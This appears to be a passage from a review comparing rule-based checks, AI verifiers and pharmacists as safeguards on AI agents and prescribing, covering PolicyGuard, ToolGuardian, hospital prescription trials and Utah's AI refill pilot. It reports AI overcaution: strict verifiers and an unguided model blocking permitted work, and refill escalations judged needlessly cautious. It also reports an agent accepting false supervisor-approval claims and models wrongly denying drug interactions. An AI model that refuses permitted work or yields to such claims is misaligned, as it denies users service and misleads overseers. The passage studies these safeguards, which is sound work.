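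With GPT-5.4 as agent and verifier, the agent refused every request that the policy forbids under both versions. The strict version blocked 60.1% of attempted changes and the advisory version 44.1%. The agent completed permitted tasks in 28.8% of trials under the strict version and 44.2% under the advisory one. The strict verifier had only the checklist, not the policy itself, which may explain part of this difference.

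The researchers also compared the advisory verifier with the generated guard code by Zwerdling and colleagues. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent handled correctly in all four attempts:

| Agent | No check | Guard code | Advisory verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The guard code made two of the three agents less successful because it blocked too many permitted changes. It reads only the tool call, so it can't tell whether the customer has agreed to a booking. The verifier relied on the conversation for this. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of the verifier without the checklist, it let no change through in 104 trials of permitted tasks. Some of the verifier's advantage therefore comes from access to the conversation. A rule-based gate can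 also read the customer's messages, as the one in *NOMOS* does.

The gains are smaller elsewhere. In retail and in telecoms, the advisory verifier added one successful task out of 114.

Separating the verifier from the agent also matters. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own tool calls with the same policy and checklist, it succeeded in 50% of airline tasks, compared with 58% when another copy of GPT-5.4 reviewed them. The difference is only four tasks out of 50, and the researchers ran this comparison with only one model.

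*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared rules and a model more directly by giving both the same facts. A set of logic rules, a hand-written Python program and the model gpt-oss-120b each had to allow or block 20 uses of tools. Some were dangerous only in combination, such as reading records from a database and then posting an update to an outside service.

All three got all 20 scenarios right. The researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show only that all three applied the rules as intended. As Ravindran and Deochake write, "determinism is not the same as correctness", and the rules may still miss some dangers.

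When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt, it got 15 of 20 scenarios right, wrongly allowing one and wrongly blocking four. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores imply that only six scenarios were acceptable, so the model blocked most of the acceptable ones. When the researchers removed the Python program's rules about combinations, the program wrongly allowed four scenarios. An incomplete rule set can thus allow something dangerous without any warning, while a model with incomplete instructions may compensate by refusing too much.

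### A pharmacist who sees both

A person can also make the final decision after seeing the model's review. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six pharmacists and 40 invented hospital patients with 91 prescribing errors in total. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model's help, but the differences between pharmacist, model and both together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Among errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and pharmacists with the model found 66%.

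The model's help seems to have made pharmacists worse at identifying dosing errors. They identified 52% alone and only 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and that the model's general training data may not have included current guidelines. The model, Claude, also had no drug reference to consult in this part of the study. The researchers used it without retrieval because, in an earlier comparison, retrieved reference material had improved the other models but not Claude, which scored 51% without it and 49% with it.

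A later trial at a Shanghai hospital gave the model a reference for every drug. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), software matches each drug's code to its package insert and adds the text to the prompt. If it finds no match, it flags the drug for manual review, so a failed lookup is visible. The model, Qwen3-14B, is small enough to run on the hospital's own server. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions, 62 of which had a problem according to senior colleagues:

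| Reviewer | Problem prescriptions flagged, of 62 | Acceptable prescriptions flagged, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model with package inserts | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with the model's alerts | 61 | 5 |

Combining the verdicts from the first two rows by vote could not have matched the result in the third. Requiring both to flag a problem would have caught only 34 problems, and accepting a flag from either would have produced at least 15 false alarms. The pharmacists did better because each alert included the relevant text from the insert, so they could judge the reason for it. They dismissed 11 alerts, 10 of them correctly.

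They may have been more accurate than the table suggests. The senior pharmacists later re-examined disputed prescriptions and decided that three had a real problem after all. The reported totals imply that these were three of the five "false alarms" that the junior pharmacists had accepted. By then the senior pharmacists knew which prescriptions the reviewers had flagged, and this could have influenced their decisions.

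The pharmacists also found all 11 dosing errors with the alerts and 5 without them. Ong and colleagues found the opposite. The package inserts may explain the difference, although 11 errors are too few to be sure.

The trial provides little evidence about drug interactions, because none of the 62 prescriptions contained a significant one. This system may be weakest on interactions. Even with the inserts, the model made false statements about 10 prescriptions, and 8 of these concerned interactions. The trial also can't show whether pharmacists would notice a problem that the model missed, because the model missed none. Pharmacists spent about half as long on each prescription when they had the alerts, and Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may give unflagged prescriptions too little attention.

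### Does an agent call an optional checker when it should?

In the designs so far, software runs the checker or supplies the reference material. If the agent decides when to use the checker, recall falls whenever it skips a hazardous order. For example, if it consults the clinic's checker on only 80% of hazardous orders, recall drops from 68% to 54% (0.80 × 0.68).

Agents can be trained to choose tools well. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on about 85,000 worked examples, with an average of three tool calls each, to select from 211 tools for looking up drugs and diseases. The agent answered 92.1% of open-ended questions about drugs correctly, up to 25.8% better than GPT-4o. But these questions ask about drugs directly, so the need for a lookup is obvious. A prescribing agent asked to treat a patient's anxiety has to think of the interaction check itself.

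Models without tools often fail to do this. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, had models act as doctors for simulated patients and turned the models' mistakes into test questions. One patient mentioned taking ibuprofen and asked about bad interactions. The model suggested antidepressants such as sertraline and said there were no major interactions, although combining them with ibuprofen raises the risk of stomach and gut bleeding.

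On 24 questions about drug interactions, GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer to 14, GPT-5.2 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 8. One question tested whether the model would screen a patient's medicines for interactions at all, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and at least four other models failed it. These scores exaggerate how often models fail, because Proniakin and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already got wrong. Another language model marked the answers.

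Neither study measured how often an agent with access to a checker skips a necessary call. But the mistakes show that a model may not mention interactions even when the patient asks about them. The clinic should therefore run the interaction check automatically on every order and reserve optional tools for less predictable questions, such as which other antibiotics would suit the patient.

### Utah's renewal pilot

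Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system built by the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of permitted drugs at 192. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

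The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatments or renewing controlled drugs, whatever it concludes, and hard stops enforce the ban on controlled drugs. Within these limits, the AI checks for contraindications before it approves a renewal and sends uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request and so can overrule any approval by the AI.

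Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons overly cautious.

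For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, including about two that neither physician supported. It held back the other 28, and up to nine of those decisions seemed overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit.

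Doctronic can respond to the cautious escalations by adjusting the system to approve more renewals. That would remove some needless delays, but it could let through more that a physician would have questioned. In the second phase, the company plans to review only 10% of cases. If about 3% of recommended renewals are still doubtful, most of those will go ahead without a physician seeing them.

Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the system checks drug interactions on every renewal, without relying on the AI to start the check. But the check depends on knowing what the patient takes. Without the patient's health record, even a perfect interaction database could report no problems for a patient who forgets to mention warfarin. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office considered whether to make access to that record a condition of the pilot. In April, Utah's medical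 licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board and the state office have since set up a joint working group.

### Should the model be able to overrule a rule?

The main argument for letting a model overrule a rule is that rules raise many false alarms, and a model can consider details of the case that the rule leaves out. PharmGraph-Auditor raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the hospital's rules. The advisory verifier in *PolicyGuard* let through more permitted tasks than the strict one, but no more forbidden ones.

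A model that may only add objections can't weaken the checker's protection, but its objections are not free. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026), researchers gave 280 important drug pairs to ClinicalKey AI, a model that answers from medical literature, and to the database Lexidrug. The two agreed on how the drugs interact in more than 99% of cases. They disagreed about what to do:

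| Recommendation | Lexidrug | ClinicalKey AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 110 | 174 |
| Modify the treatment | 108 | 32 |

Some cancer drugs, for instance, need stomach acid to be absorbed, and common heartburn medicines reduce that acid. Lexidrug often treated the problem as manageable, while ClinicalKey AI frequently advised against the combination. Following that advice could leave a patient with untreated heartburn or a less effective cancer drug. ClinicalKey AI also rated the evidence as strong for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in Lexidrug, so its evidence ratings would be a poor way to decide which of its objections to act on. The study had no data on patient outcomes, so it can't rule out that some of ClinicalKey AI's stricter advice reflects newer research.

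The case against letting the model overrule the checker is strongest when the model lacks the knowledge the checker supplies. A model that doesn't recognise an interaction is poorly equipped to judge whether a warning about it matters. The text of the warning can supply some of that knowledge, as it did for the pharmacists in Shanghai, but only if it explains the danger rather than just grading it.

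A model can also accept a false claim. When customers in *PolicyGuard* falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the agent refused 21 of 24 forbidden tasks in all four attempts, down from all 24 but still more than the 18 without a verifier. A rule that checks the company's own records for an approval would not be affected by the claim.

A reasonable compromise is to let the model clear some flags but not others. Only a doctor could override an absolute contraindication. For manageable interactions, such as the clinic's warfarin example, the model could clear the flag by adding the required precautions to the order. Ordinary software can confirm that the precautions are there, so the clinic doesn't have to trust the model's account of why the order is safe.

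The model's own objections are better used to prompt a question or an extra test than to block an order. In the intensive-care study, GPT-5 warned so often that blocking every order it flagged would delay a lot of treatment. If a particular objection regularly proves correct, the clinic can turn it into a rule.

Before the clinic lets the model overrule any rule on real orders, it can record which flags the model would have dismissed and ask a pharmacist to review them. It will need many of these flags to estimate the model's error rate well. The pharmacists in Shanghai were wrong about one of 11 dismissals, and a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.
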